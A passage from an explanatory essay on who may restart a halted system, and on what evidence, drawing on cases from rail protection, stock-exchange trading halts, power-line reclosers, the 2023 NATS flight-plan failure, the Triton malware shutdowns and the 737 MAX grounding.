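The strategy group estimated that accidents TPWS could influence still caused harm equivalent to 0.66 deaths a year, counting injuries as fractions of a death. It considered it reasonable to spend about £2.4 million a year to remove all of this risk. But the estimate assumed that the industry had largely solved the problem of reset and continue, so it is a poor guide to what better panels would be worth.

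### Needless stops and distrust

Many drivers knew TPWS mainly from stops they considered needless. The system also checks speed before certain speed restrictions and before the buffers at the end of a station track. Because modern trains brake well, drivers often believed they would have slowed down in time. Data from the trains often showed that they had exceeded the set speed by only 1 or 2 mph. The equipment had worked as designed, so these were not spurious trips, but they frustrated drivers who felt in control.

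The industry feared that such stops taught drivers to distrust the system, so that after passing a red signal they would assume TPWS had stopped them needlessly again. It therefore tried to reduce the number of stops. Network Rail, which owns the track, adjusted the equipment at 660 sets of buffers so that trains could approach at an indicated 10 mph. At speed restrictions, needless stops fell 39 percent, from 59 a month in 2004–05 to 36 a month in 2012–14, mainly because drivers learned where to slow down earlier. But the industry's own analysis had concluded that only a cut of more than half would have much effect on reset and continue. The industry had also hoped to remove TPWS from up to 400 speed restrictions, but found that few met the regulator's conditions.

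The evidence that distrust causes reset and continue is limited, and the strategy group itself calls the link only "possible". Purley fits the argument well, but two other EWS cases from 2006 do not. The driver at Newport never realized that TPWS had stopped him, so he could not have distrusted the intervention. A driver at Reading knew that he had passed a red signal, but reset TPWS and drove on because he thought he should move his train somewhere safer. Fewer needless stops would probably not have changed what either driver did.

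Drivers also received mixed messages about false trips. A 2009 review of the rules proposed deleting an instruction on "spurious" TPWS operation because engineers now considered such operation technically impossible. Yet the industry was also counting unwarranted brake applications caused by faulty equipment on trains and track, so a driver who had experienced one had reason to doubt the official view.

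Needless stops also discouraged reporting. Each one required a call to the signaller and a written report, and could lead to disciplinary action. RSSB estimated that TPWS applied the brakes about three times as often as drivers correctly reported. One operator began checking its trains' data recorders every day, and unreported stops fell almost to zero. The checks also revealed places where the track equipment was badly positioned or wrongly set, so the company could prevent some of the needless stops.

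### The position in 2026

TPWS remains the legal minimum. ORR's guidance requires operators to install systems that continuously supervise a train's speed wherever reasonably practicable, but in 2015 the industry expected to rely on TPWS for another 25 to 35 years. RSSB still lists its 2015 *AWS and TPWS Handbook* for drivers and signallers as live, with a review due in December 2026.

Trains passed red signals 306 times in 2024–25, up 6 percent on the year before, according to the rail union RMT's summary, *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*. The figure for 2014 was 291. These totals do not show how many drivers then reset the protection system and continued. RSSB's *Key messages from risk groups* reports that in September 2025 an industry group was still working to improve the data on passed signals and the analysis of why trains pass them.

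ORR (2026) published its annual safety report on July 14, a few weeks after two trains collided at Elstow, near Bedford, killing one driver and injuring many other people. Investigations were still under way, so the collision is not yet evidence for or against any rule about restarting trains.

### What the second person can and cannot see

Purley supports the principle that permission to restart should come from someone who can see the hazard. The driver had a plausible explanation for the stop, and three green signals seemed to support it. A call to the signaller would have corrected him at once. Looking harder at the signals would not have, although he might have noticed that the points ahead were set against him.

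Signallers can also be unsure which signals have TPWS, because their panels may not show it and they have to learn it from local instructions. Some have told a driver reporting a trip that there was no TPWS equipment nearby, then remembered that there was. Signallers also sometimes forget to remind a driver to press the override before passing a red signal with permission, and TPWS stops the train again.

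Drivers can mistake a signaller's question for an instruction. When one company first practiced TPWS trips on a simulator, the signaller would ask, "Have you isolated TPWS?" The signaller was only asking about the state of the equipment, but drivers commonly replied that they had not isolated it and would do so now, which would switch off their protection.

If the protection equipment has failed and the driver has to switch it off completely, the rules limit the train to 40 mph on routes with TPWS until a second competent person joins the driver in the cab. The train can then run at normal speed, except in fog or falling snow, as far as a place where the operator can take it out of service or rearrange it.

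All of this takes time, and drivers have a timetable to keep. RAIB found that the Purley driver believed the proper reset was too slow, and that this contributed to the incident. His shortcut saved about half a minute on the reset, plus the time for a call. Afterwards, the train needed a new driver and a brake test, and it left at 13:40, more than two and a half hours late.

Waiting is also risky, because a halted train blocks the line. The law does not require TPWS at signals that only protect the back of the train ahead, so if a driver coming up behind misses a red signal, that train may not stop automatically. The driver of the halted train may not know that another train is approaching. The signaller can see both trains on the panel and is better placed to judge whether the first should wait or move.

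## Who reopens a market after trading has halted?

When the price of an American stock moves too far too fast, the exchange that lists it stops trading for five minutes, collects orders, and reopens at a price those orders support. It uses orders to set the price because a share's worth depends on what investors will pay for it at that moment. Nobody has to explain the price move before trading resumes. After a computer failure, the exchange again decides when to reopen, but it also has to know whether its own system works and whether the brokers who use it are ready.

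### The rules for a paused stock

American exchanges run these pauses under a joint agreement, the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan. Because a share can trade on more than a dozen exchanges at once, the plan makes the share's primary listing exchange responsible for pausing and reopening trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves changes to the plan. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the current text with some proposed additions.

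Trades may take place only within a band around the recent price:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The percentage is normally 5 for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10 for most other shares above $3. If sellers' best offer falls to the lower limit and those orders are still there 15 seconds later, the listing exchange must declare a pause. Trading in the stock then stops on every exchange, but traders can still post orders.

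Five minutes after a pause begins, the listing exchange must try to reopen the stock through its usual auction. The pause ends only when the exchange reports a reopening price, so five minutes is a minimum. The exchange can extend the auction if it doesn't produce an acceptable price. It can also declare a regulatory halt, for instance because the company is about to release important news, in which case the five-minute rule no longer applies.

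The listing exchange loses control over the reopening if its technology fails. It must announce that it cannot reopen the stock, and other exchanges may then resume trading once they have new price bands and at least ten minutes have passed since the pause began. If a stock is paused in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the listing exchange tries to hold a closing auction instead of reopening the stock normally. If it has not held the auction within five minutes of the close, other exchanges may trade the stock.

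The exchanges want a stricter rule for the overnight trading they plan to protect from December 2026. If the listing exchange halted a stock between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., the stock could not reopen before 4 a.m., when more people are trading. Waiting would be safer than holding an auction with few buyers, but it could leave an investor unable to sell for seven hours.

Separate rules halt the whole market. Exchanges adopted the first of these in October 1988, after the 1987 crash, according to Westlaw Journal (2020). According to the broker Pepperstone, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the market index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the session.

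### A small reopening auction

Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $40, which puts the lower limit at $38. Sellers offer shares at $38, nobody buys them all within 15 seconds, and the listing exchange declares a pause. During the next five minutes, buyers place these orders (all the figures are invented):

- 300 shares at up to $39
- 400 shares at up to $38
- 500 shares at up to $37
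- 600 shares at up to $36

Sellers offer 600 shares at $36 or more, 400 at $37 or more, 300 at $38 or more and 200 at $39 or more. The exchange adds up how many shares each side would trade at each price:

| Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |
| $38 | 700 | 1,300 | 700 |
| $37 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $36 | 1,800 | 600 | 600 |

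More shares can trade at $37 than at any other price, so the stock reopens there. All 1,000 shares trade at that price, including those bought by people who had offered $39. Unfilled orders for another 200 shares at $37 stay in the market when ordinary trading resumes.

Exchanges also set a collar, which limits how far the auction price can move. Suppose the collar in this auction does not allow a price below $38. At $38, sellers offer 1,300 shares but buyers want only 700, which leaves 600 unsold. If the exchange reopens anyway, those shares may push the price back down. If it extends the auction and new buyers offer $38 for 600 shares, the stock can reopen with all 1,300 shares sold.

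New buyers will come only if they know they are needed. The plan therefore requires publication of the auction's reference price, its collars and the number of extensions so far. On Xetra, Frankfurt's electronic market, traders can watch a provisional price while they enter, change or delete orders during an auction of at least two minutes. The German finance site finanzen.net argues in *Schutz vor extremer Volatilität* that a price based on many orders is more reliable than one based on just two orders in a fast-moving market.

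### Why a clock can replace an investigation

At Salem, each restart carried the same danger, however long the operators waited, until somebody found the fault in the reactor breakers. A sudden fall in a share price may have no fault behind it. The company may have announced bad news, in which case the lower price is correct, or a large seller may have arrived when few buyers were watching. The exchange does not need to know which, because in both cases investors need time to read the news and send orders.

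If the auction attracts too few buyers, the exchange can extend the halt. If it reopens trading too early, the price may reach the edge of its band and trigger another pause, somewhat like a machine that restarts automatically and stops again when the fault returns. Anyone who sold at a bad price before the second pause has lost money, but the exchange can try again to reopen trading within minutes.

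This reasoning fails when a computer error caused the price move, because waiting five minutes does not fix faulty software. In June 2024, a glitch during a software update led the New York Stock Exchange to halt about 40 stocks by mistake and display trades at prices 99 percent too low, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Frustration, Confusion Ripple Across Markets on CME Outage* (2025). The rules rely on the listing exchange to notice such a problem in time and declare a longer halt, but in the first few minutes an error can look much like a panic.

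### August 24, 2015

The pauses had their first big test on the morning of August 24, 2015. Before regular trading began at 9:30, the most heavily traded exchange-traded fund (ETF), which follows the S&P 500 index, had fallen more than 5 percent from its previous close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). ETFs hold a collection of shares or other assets and trade like a single share.

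Many of these funds then stopped trading. Markets Media reported an estimate, cited by SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar, that exchanges halted ETFs more than 1,000 times that morning, about 85 percent of the day's halts. Some funds also traded far below the value of their assets, which suggests that their prices didn't fall simply because of bad news.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy found that funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. They also found that trading volume had jumped while the supply of orders to trade against had shrunk, so giving buyers time to return was a sensible remedy. However, the reopening auctions did not always let them buy.

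The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* describes how NYSE Arca, which ran many of these auctions, applied price collars when it reopened the funds. The collars slowed the funds' recovery. If a fund had fallen too far, the exchange could not reopen it above the collar, even if a buyer offered a fair price. Many auctions ended with orders unfilled. Those orders could then push the price to the edge of its new band and trigger another pause, so a fund could halt repeatedly while its price was recovering.

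The collars probably did protect some investors from extreme prices. The SEC's staff found that reopening prices varied much less on NYSE Arca than on other listing exchanges. A wider collar would have let the funds recover faster, but it would also have let a badly thought-out order set the price. Extending the auction partly avoids this tradeoff, because the exchange can start with a narrow collar and wait for more orders.

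As Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, the SEC's 88-page note made no policy recommendations. In March 2017, the SEC (2017) published the exchanges' unanimous proposal to release more information about each reopening, which is now part of the LULD Plan. Under the plan's current text, other markets must wait for the listing exchange's reopening price unless its technology has failed or the trading day is ending. The plan's website still describes what seems to be an older rule, under which the listing exchange could extend a pause by five minutes and all markets could then resume.

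### Tokyo stays shut for a day

At 7:04 a.m. on October 1, 2020, a memory module failed in a storage device at the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A second device should have taken over automatically, but a wrong setting prevented it. The exchange could not send out market data, so it could not open at 9 a.m. as usual. Its normal commands for suspending trading also depended on the failed device, so at 8:54 staff cut the network connections to brokers instead.

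Staff identified the error and switched to the second device later that morning. They could then have rebooted the trading system, but that would have cancelled the orders brokers had already sent in for the day, and brokers would have had to work out which ones to send again. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures (1st meeting)* (2020) records that the exchange asked brokers and data companies what would happen if it reopened that day. Only a limited number of brokers could do what was needed, and the exchange expected confusion over the orders it already held. At 11:45, it announced that it would stay shut all day. It replaced the hardware, rebooted the system that day, and reopened the next morning.

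A reboot would also have left little time for trading. It took two and a half hours, so one begun at 11:45 a.m. would have finished at about 2:15 p.m., 45 minutes before the 3 p.m. close. Given how few brokers were ready, staying shut was probably the right decision by then. With agreed rules, the exchange could have started asking brokers to prepare several hours earlier.

Japan's Financial Services Agency reached a similar view, according to a statement by the exchange's parent company, Japan Exchange Group (2020). The regulator found that the lack of clear rules for resuming trading was "a major obstacle" to reopening that day, as was the unusual way staff had stopped trading. Brokers had not prepared their systems or held drills because nobody had agreed what they would have to do. Under the slogan "Never Stop", the exchange had put preventing failures ahead of recovering from them.

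On November 30, the agency ordered the exchange to write rules for reopening and practice them with brokers. The exchange's president resigned the same day, and the group's chief executive took a 50 percent pay cut for four months. The agency thus punished the exchange partly for being unable to restart, unlike the NRC, which had kept Salem shut because the plant had restarted too readily.

### The reopening rules Tokyo adopted

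The exchange set up a council of brokers, investors and technology companies, with the regulator as an observer. The existing emergency plan had standards for halting trading but none for resuming it. The council met three times between October 2020 and March 2021, and a smaller working group dealt with the practical details.

Under the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Trading resumption through a system reboot*, trades that the system completed before the failure remain valid, but a reboot cancels all other orders. Brokers must normally resend their customers' orders, unless they have agreed otherwise with the customer. If an order was partly filled, the broker must link the new order for the remaining shares to the original one.

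The reboot also resets base prices to their values at the start of the day. If a share started the day with a base price of 100 yen and had fallen to 88 yen when the system failed, trading resumes with a base price of 100 yen. Some restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares) also return to their state at the start of the day. Brokers need to know this before they resend orders, because the exchange may reject some that it would have accepted before the failure.

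The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Proposed Revision to "Contingency Plan with Regard to Trading"* (2021) makes brokers' readiness part of the decision to reopen. The main benchmark is whether the brokers unable to take part usually account for more than 50 percent of trading by value. If they accounted for 55 percent, the exchange would generally stay shut. If a broker with a 10 percent share then fixed its system, the figure would fall to 45 percent and the exchange could consider reopening.

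The exchange also considers whether ordinary investors can trade, using rough benchmarks of 30 percent of trading value and five brokers that handle their orders. Staff check this by contacting a responsible person at each broker. Once the exchange decides to reopen, it must allow at least 15 minutes for orders to come in and at least 15 minutes for trading. It can depart from the percentages if they do not suit the failure.

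Several of the companies affected had doubts. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of Public Comments on "Proposed Revision to Contingency Plan"* (2021) records BofA Securities Japan's objection that a broker could save money on backup systems and then argue that reopening without it would be unfair. The objection has some force because, although one small broker could not keep the market shut under the 50 percent benchmark, several large ones with the same weakness might. BofA asked for minimum standards or, failing that, for brokers to publish their recovery plans. The exchange replied that brokers' systems differed too much for a uniform standard.

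The fund manager BlackRock wanted to know in advance which brokers would be ready so that it could send them its orders. The exchange declined to announce this because a failure would affect each broker and its customers differently. A market could therefore pass the 50 percent test while an investor had no working broker, and the investor might learn this only after trading resumed.

Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures Summary of 3rd Meeting* (2021) records that a member asked which body would decide to reopen trading and was told the decision would be left to the exchange. Members also questioned whether 15 minutes of trading would produce a fair price. One large investor said it was not ideal but could manage. Another member warned that drills could become an empty routine as staff changed.

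Problems outside the trading system can also delay a market's opening. On June 30, 2026, the company that keeps records of share ownership in Sri Lanka tried to suspend accounts that had been inactive for more than 15 years, and accidentally suspended some active ones. Traders discovered this the next morning while entering orders before the opening. Lanka Business Online's *Technical Glitch Halts Stock Market Opening; Trading Delayed* (2026) reports that officials extended the order-entry period until staff had restored the accounts, and trading began at 11 a.m. Because no trades had taken place, the owners of working accounts had to wait but did not get to trade before everyone else.

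### How CME reopened in November 2025

CME Group, which runs the large American futures exchanges, chose its own reopening times after a cooling failure on November 27, 2025. The failure was at a data center near Chicago that another company, CyrusOne, ran for CME. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, CME told clients in a one-line email that its markets had halted. About 50 minutes later, it said it expected to solve the problem "in the near term", according to The DESK's *CME markets down as data centre overheats*. Most of its markets stayed shut until the next morning.

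Bloomberg reporters Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, reported that CME decided against moving to its backup site near New York because the information it had suggested a short outage. The choice looks poor in hindsight, but a backup site helps only if it does not share the fault. When India's Multi Commodity Exchange moved to its backup in October 2025, as the rules required, the same limit on trading capacity stopped it there too, according to Outlook Business' *MCX Disruption Due to Predefined Trade Limit, May Face SEBI Penalty*. That exchange postponed its opening from 9:00 to 9:30, then to 10:00 and 10:30, before it stopped giving a time.

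CME reopened its currency market first, then futures and options at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time. MNI's *CME to Reopen at 8:30 Eastern Time* reported the 8:30 opening about 16 minutes beforehand. CME canceled orders that were due to expire that day but kept orders with no expiry date if it had acknowledged them. Traders therefore had less to resend than Tokyo's brokers would have had after a reboot, but they still had to check which orders remained.

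When futures trading resumed, some market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, held back until they could be sure the problem was fixed. CME Direct, a trading platform the exchange provides to customers, stayed offline for most of the day. Tokyo's rules would have required CME, before reopening, to consider how much of normal trading these absent participants accounted for. CME restored trading sooner for those who could use it, but they had fewer people to trade with.

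## How much must be known before a restart?

Rules for restarting differ in how much somebody must know first. The least strict rule lets equipment retry at once, with no investigation. A stricter rule allows a few retries before a lockout that only a person can end. Other rules require the people in charge to find the cause of the trip, and the strictest also require them to prove that a fix has removed the danger. The right choice depends on how often the cause goes away by itself and what a failed restart or a longer wait would do. A timer may be enough for a stock exchange, but a broken brake needs to be repaired.

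### Power lines that switch themselves back on

When a branch touches an overhead power line, it causes a fault, meaning that current flows where it should not. A recloser is a switch that cuts the power during a fault, waits a moment, and turns it on again. By then the branch may have sprung back, or a squirrel that bridged two wires may have fallen off. After lightning, the pause lets the ionized air that carried the current disperse, according to EEPower.

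S&C Electric, which sells protective equipment for power lines, estimates that 70 to 80 percent of faults pass in this way. Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, cite studies in which as many as 90 percent of faults cleared within three retries. They warn that even the newest of these studies is decades old and its findings may no longer hold.

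A common recloser setting is "four trips to lockout", which means the recloser retries up to three times and locks out after the fourth trip. The first two trips are fast, and the last two are deliberately delayed to give a fuse nearer the fault time to blow, so that fewer customers lose power.

Utilities do not always investigate after lockout ends the automatic retries. A survey reported by the Electrical Safety Authority (2022), which oversees electrical safety in Ontario, asked utilities whether they try again about a minute after automatic reclosing has failed. Three said yes, one said no, and seven said it varied. Five said it depended on whether the line ran overhead or underground. This makes sense because a branch that causes a fault on an overhead line can fall off and clear the fault, which cannot happen on a buried cable. Eight of the eleven said no code, regulation or statute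 dictated what they did.

The lockout can also fail. Wischkaemper and colleagues at Texas A&M University, who monitor power lines, recorded twelve cases in which a recloser kept retrying long after it should have stopped, in one case 1,100 times. Another tripped and retried 740 times, and six months later did so about 320 times in 22 minutes. In most cases, the company that owned the line did not know this was happening. The researchers suspect that the lockout mechanism fails in an older, hydraulic type of recloser, but they do not know exactly how. Every retry sends another burst of current through the fault, which can start a fire or damage the wire until it burns through.

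### What a failed retry reveals

A failed retry is evidence that a fault is lasting. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 faults, 200 are lasting, such as a broken wire, and 800 are passing. Lasting faults never clear by themselves, while a passing fault has an 80% chance of clearing on each retry.

The first retry restores power after 640 of the 1,000 faults. Of the 360 that remain, 200 are lasting, so the probability that any one of them is lasting has risen from 0.2 to 0.56. The second retry clears another 128 and raises the probability to 0.86. After n failed retries:

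P(lasting) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ)

The term 0.2ⁿ is the chance that a passing fault survives n retries.

Whether to try again also depends on the costs. Suppose that sending a crew to inspect the line keeps customers without power long enough to cost $2,000, and that each failed retry does $200 of damage to equipment. If a retry fails, the company bears the damage and still has to send the crew:

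Expected cost of retrying = chance that the retry fails × ($200 + $2,000)

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is lasting | Chance that the next retry fails | Expected cost of retrying | Cost of sending a crew now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | $792 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | $1,418 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | $1,957 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $2,145 | $2,000 |

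On these figures, the company should retry three times and then stop, which matches four trips to lockout. The third retry saves only $43 on average, so slightly different costs would change the best number of retries.

The example assumes that a lasting fault always trips the recloser again, but a real one may not. According to Wischkaemper and colleagues, a live wire lying on the ground can draw less current than the line's ordinary customers, so it is hard to detect. The recloser might then stay on, and the retry would look like a success while the wire was still dangerous to touch.

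### Fire weather

A small chance of disaster can rule out even the first retry. Suppose that in a hot, dry wind each failed retry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that does $100 million of damage. That adds $10,000 to the expected cost of a failure, so the first retry now costs:

0.36 × ($10,000 + $200 + $2,000) = $4,392

This is more than twice the cost of sending a crew. Yet the retry would restore power 64 times in 100 and start a fire only 36 times in a million. An operator who judged by experience could see retries succeed for years and conclude that they were safe.

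The retry stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fire is above about 1 in 30,000. A company can't measure a chance that small by watching one line for a season, so the decision rests partly on judgment. It also depends on the cost of waiting. If the inspection took so long that the outage cost $6,000, a single retry would again be slightly cheaper, at $5,832. The company might still refuse to retry, because an average doesn't capture the fact that a fire can kill people and ruin the company.

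On hot, dry, windy days, when the risk of fire is high, some companies turn off the retries and set the line to trip with no deliberate delay. The same line therefore has a stricter restart rule in dry weather than in wet weather. Wischkaemper and colleagues report that some companies credit these settings with fewer wildfires, but customers also lose power more often. Before switching the line back on, a crew may have to patrol the whole section that lost power, which can take hours.

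### When the search finds nothing

Sometimes a patrol finds no cause. The company must then either restore power without knowing why the line tripped or send the crew out again.

On one line in the Texas A&M study, a failing cable fitting let through bursts of current that stopped by themselves. The researchers counted 79 bursts in six and a half months. Three came while the fire-weather settings were on, and each time 1,900 customers lost power. In the case the researchers examined most closely, the burst had ended a fraction of a second before the recloser opened, so the patrol had no active fault to find, even though the fitting was still failing.

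Better records would probably have helped more than a longer patrol. The researchers' instruments measured the current in enough detail to show each burst, which ordinary equipment often does not. In another of their cases, two reclosers had tripped 1.2 seconds apart, but the company's readily available logs were accurate only to about a minute. A rule that requires a known cause before restart is hard to meet without equipment already in place to preserve the evidence.

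### The flight plan that came back

On August 28, 2023, a British air traffic system shut itself down, and engineers restarted it several times without knowing that the same data would shut it down again. The system converts flight plans into the data that controllers see on their screens. It belonged to NATS, the country's main provider of air traffic control.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which the system received at 8:32 a.m. To extract the British part of the route, the software identified where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the same code, DVL, as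 Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted Deauville because the original plan contained the code DVL, which there referred to Devil's Lake.

The aircraft now appeared to leave Britain before it had arrived. The software treated this as a critical error and shut down to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. A backup system took over, received the same flight plan, and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a busy hour when the system was working.

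An engineer on site tried to restart the software at 8:59. A specialist gave advice remotely, then drove in through heavy traffic and arrived at 11:47. For about the next half hour, the engineers tried full restarts, powering off the hardware as well.

None of this could have worked. A separate system passed the plans to the software and removed each one from its queue only after the software confirmed that it had processed it. The software always stopped before it could confirm the bad plan, so the same plan was first in line each time the engineers reconnected the two systems. They had set up another queue to hold back new plans, but did not know that the bad one was still in the original one.

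The backup's failure was already, in effect, a failed retry. The two systems stood in separate rooms with separate power supplies, so when both stopped within seconds, the most likely cause was something they shared, either the software or the data. Restarting the machines changed neither. This is much easier to see in hindsight, and the first restart took little effort to try. But the later attempts took hours and tested roughly the same idea.

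At 12:39 p.m., the engineers called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose staff understood how the two systems worked together. By 12:58 the manufacturer had told them to move the waiting messages into a separate queue. This isolated the bad plan and let the others through. According to NATS's own investigation, nobody could yet explain why the plan had stopped the software.

The engineers restarted the system in stages. They ran a batch of test plans at 1:26, did further checks, and resumed automatic processing at 2:27. Controllers began to relax the limits on air traffic at 3:24 and lifted the last of them at 6:03. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure.

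When NATS restarted the system, it knew what had triggered the stop but not why, and that was probably enough. The failed restarts had in effect tested whether the plan was the trigger, because the software stopped whenever the plan was in the queue and ran once it was removed. If another such plan had arrived that afternoon, the software would most likely have shut itself off again before sending out anything false, and the harm would have been more delay. NATS soon added filters to catch similar plans, and it corrected the software on the night of September 18.

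NATS also concluded that its staff would most likely have solved the problem sooner if they had called the manufacturer earlier. It recommended guidance on how long staff may wait, or what else must happen, before they call. Somewhat like lockout on a recloser, such a limit would end a series of similar attempts and bring in someone who knows more.

### Two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

Restarting without knowing what caused the shutdown is far more dangerous when the safety equipment may be compromised. The Triton malware reportedly shut down a Saudi plant twice in 2017. After the first shutdown, staff restarted the plant while the attackers were still inside its network.

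The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announces an indictment of an employee of a Russian defense ministry institute. It alleges that he and others installed the malware, and that this caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. The announcement does not name the plant or date the shutdowns. The other details come from press reports, some of which rely on anonymous sources.

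E&E News identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. It reported that a safety controller tripped part of the plant on a Saturday in June 2017, although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from the controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, ran tests and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of August 4, the safety system tripped part of the plant again. This time, engineers searched more widely and noticed strange traffic between the office network and the computers that ran the plant. Investigators then found Triton, which had infected at least six controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

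Accounts of the June investigation conflict. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, said Schneider had blamed a mechanical fault, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site in June. It said the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault and returned them. Cutting the power had cleared the processors' memory, so the laboratory could not tell whether an attack had caused the failure.

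On either account, somebody checked that the controller worked, but nobody established why it had tripped. A clean test should have made the trip more worrying, because if the controller and the chemical process were both working properly, something else had caused it. The memory might have shown the cause if it had not been cleared, as the breaker parts at Salem might have if staff had not lubricated them. Gutmanis called the June investigation "a missed opportunity" to find the attackers (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019).

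Attackers can use the time between a shutdown and a restart, whereas a passing fault on a power line gets no more dangerous while the company waits to retry. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports prosecutors' allegations that attackers installed an updated version of Triton on another controller several weeks after a refinery's first shutdown. After the second shutdown, they allegedly broke into a file server to look for records of how the refinery had responded. If so, the findings of a post-trip review can be valuable to attackers.

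The first two trips shut down the Petro Rabigh plant. Prosecutors say the attackers designed the malware to keep the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally, so a better version might have prevented the next trip even if the plant needed one. Nobody could count on a mistaken restart there leading to another safe stop, as it would have at NATS.

### Returning an aircraft before the inquiry ends

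The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service once its fix had been proven, while investigators were still working on one of its two crashes. In both accidents, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The directive issued when the grounding ended required new software that compares two sensors, along with other work. Ethiopia's final report on the second crash came out in December 2022, two years after the grounding ended.

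That standard differs from finding the cause because the two inquiries have different purposes. Accident investigators want a full explanation, which can cover the aircraft's design, approval and maintenance, as well as pilot training. A regulator deciding whether to lift a grounding needs to know whether the next flight will be safe. The regulator may understand the fault well enough to specify a repair long before the investigators finish, and a finished report would not by itself fix the aircraft.

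Until an inquiry is finished, there may be a second hazard that the repair does not address. This risk is serious for an aircraft because, unlike the NATS software, it cannot stop safely in midair if the fix is incomplete. The fleet stayed on the ground for 20 months, which was expensive but gave the regulator time to look beyond the most obvious fault.

### When a proven fix can replace a known cause

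It seems reasonable to restart once engineers can reproduce the failure, show that a fix prevents it, and rely on the protective equipment to stop the system if they are wrong. NATS could do most of this by the afternoon of its failure. Petro Rabigh could not in June, because the evidence was gone and the protective equipment itself was in doubt. Its staff needed either to find out what had tripped the controller or to replace or rebuild everything the attackers might have reached.

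An operator can identify a possible cause of failure without removing it. Before its system entered service in 2018, NATS knew that two places could share a code, and its design document asked for software that could handle this. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, the manufacturer found the programming more complicated than expected and missed this requirement. NATS did not catch the omission when it accepted the system.

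A fix can also still be right when the explanation of the fault changes. In June 2024, after the review was complete, NATS discovered that the original software had contained another check, which would have sent the Paris flight plan to staff for manual handling and let the system carry on with the rest. The manufacturer had left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. The review's account of the cause was therefore incomplete, but the system had already been running on the corrected software for about nine months. NATS said that the same correction would have been right for either version. The review panel wanted NATS to show the regulator evidence for this, which was sensible because engineers had chosen the fix without knowing the whole history.

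Proof should come from a test aimed at the failure, because long trouble-free operation is weaker evidence than it appears. By a common statistical rule, if something has worked N times in a row, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in N. Each of Salem's new breaker parts had passed 35 test trips, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 12. The NATS system had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018, which is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 5 million, or one failure every 20 months at about 3 million plans a year. Even that overstates the evidence for the software that failed, because many of the 15 million plans had gone through the version that still had the extra check. Feeding the Paris flight plan into the corrected software would reveal more about this fault than running another million ordinary plans.

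Some fixes do not need a complete diagnosis because they limit the damage whatever the cause. The review panel thought that the system should have set the problem flight plan aside and continued with the others. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages may amend earlier ones. These are real difficulties, since discarding a plan could leave controllers with no data on an approaching aircraft. But setting a plan aside for a person to examine is different from discarding it, and the original software had apparently been able to do this with the problem plan.

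The panel kept its view but left the idea out of its 34 numbered recommendations. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* later confirmed that the organizations concerned had acted on all 34. The regulator had separately said it would work with NATS to make sure the system could keep running through errors nobody had specified in advance.

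## How does pressure to resume change restart decisions?

A halted system costs its owner money and may leave its users without something they need, so the people who approve a restart come under pressure to hurry. In the first of the two reactor cases below, at Chalk River in Canada, this pressure moved the decision from the regulator to Parliament. In the second, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, it may have led the regulator to accept a later inspection date for a reactor that turned out to be badly damaged. Nobody in either case seems to have approved operation while believing that the reactor was dangerous.

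### Who pays for waiting

Suppose a reactor produces 900 megawatts and its owner sells the power at $40 per megawatt-hour (all figures here are invented). Each day of outage costs the owner $864,000 in sales. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage, another day of checking is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an accident by more than about 1 in 11,600.

But suppose the owner would bear only $1 billion of the damage. Based on its own losses, it would wait the extra day only if that lowered the chance of the damage by more than about 1 in 1,160, ten times as much as before. An owner can therefore restart too soon even if it judges the danger correctly.

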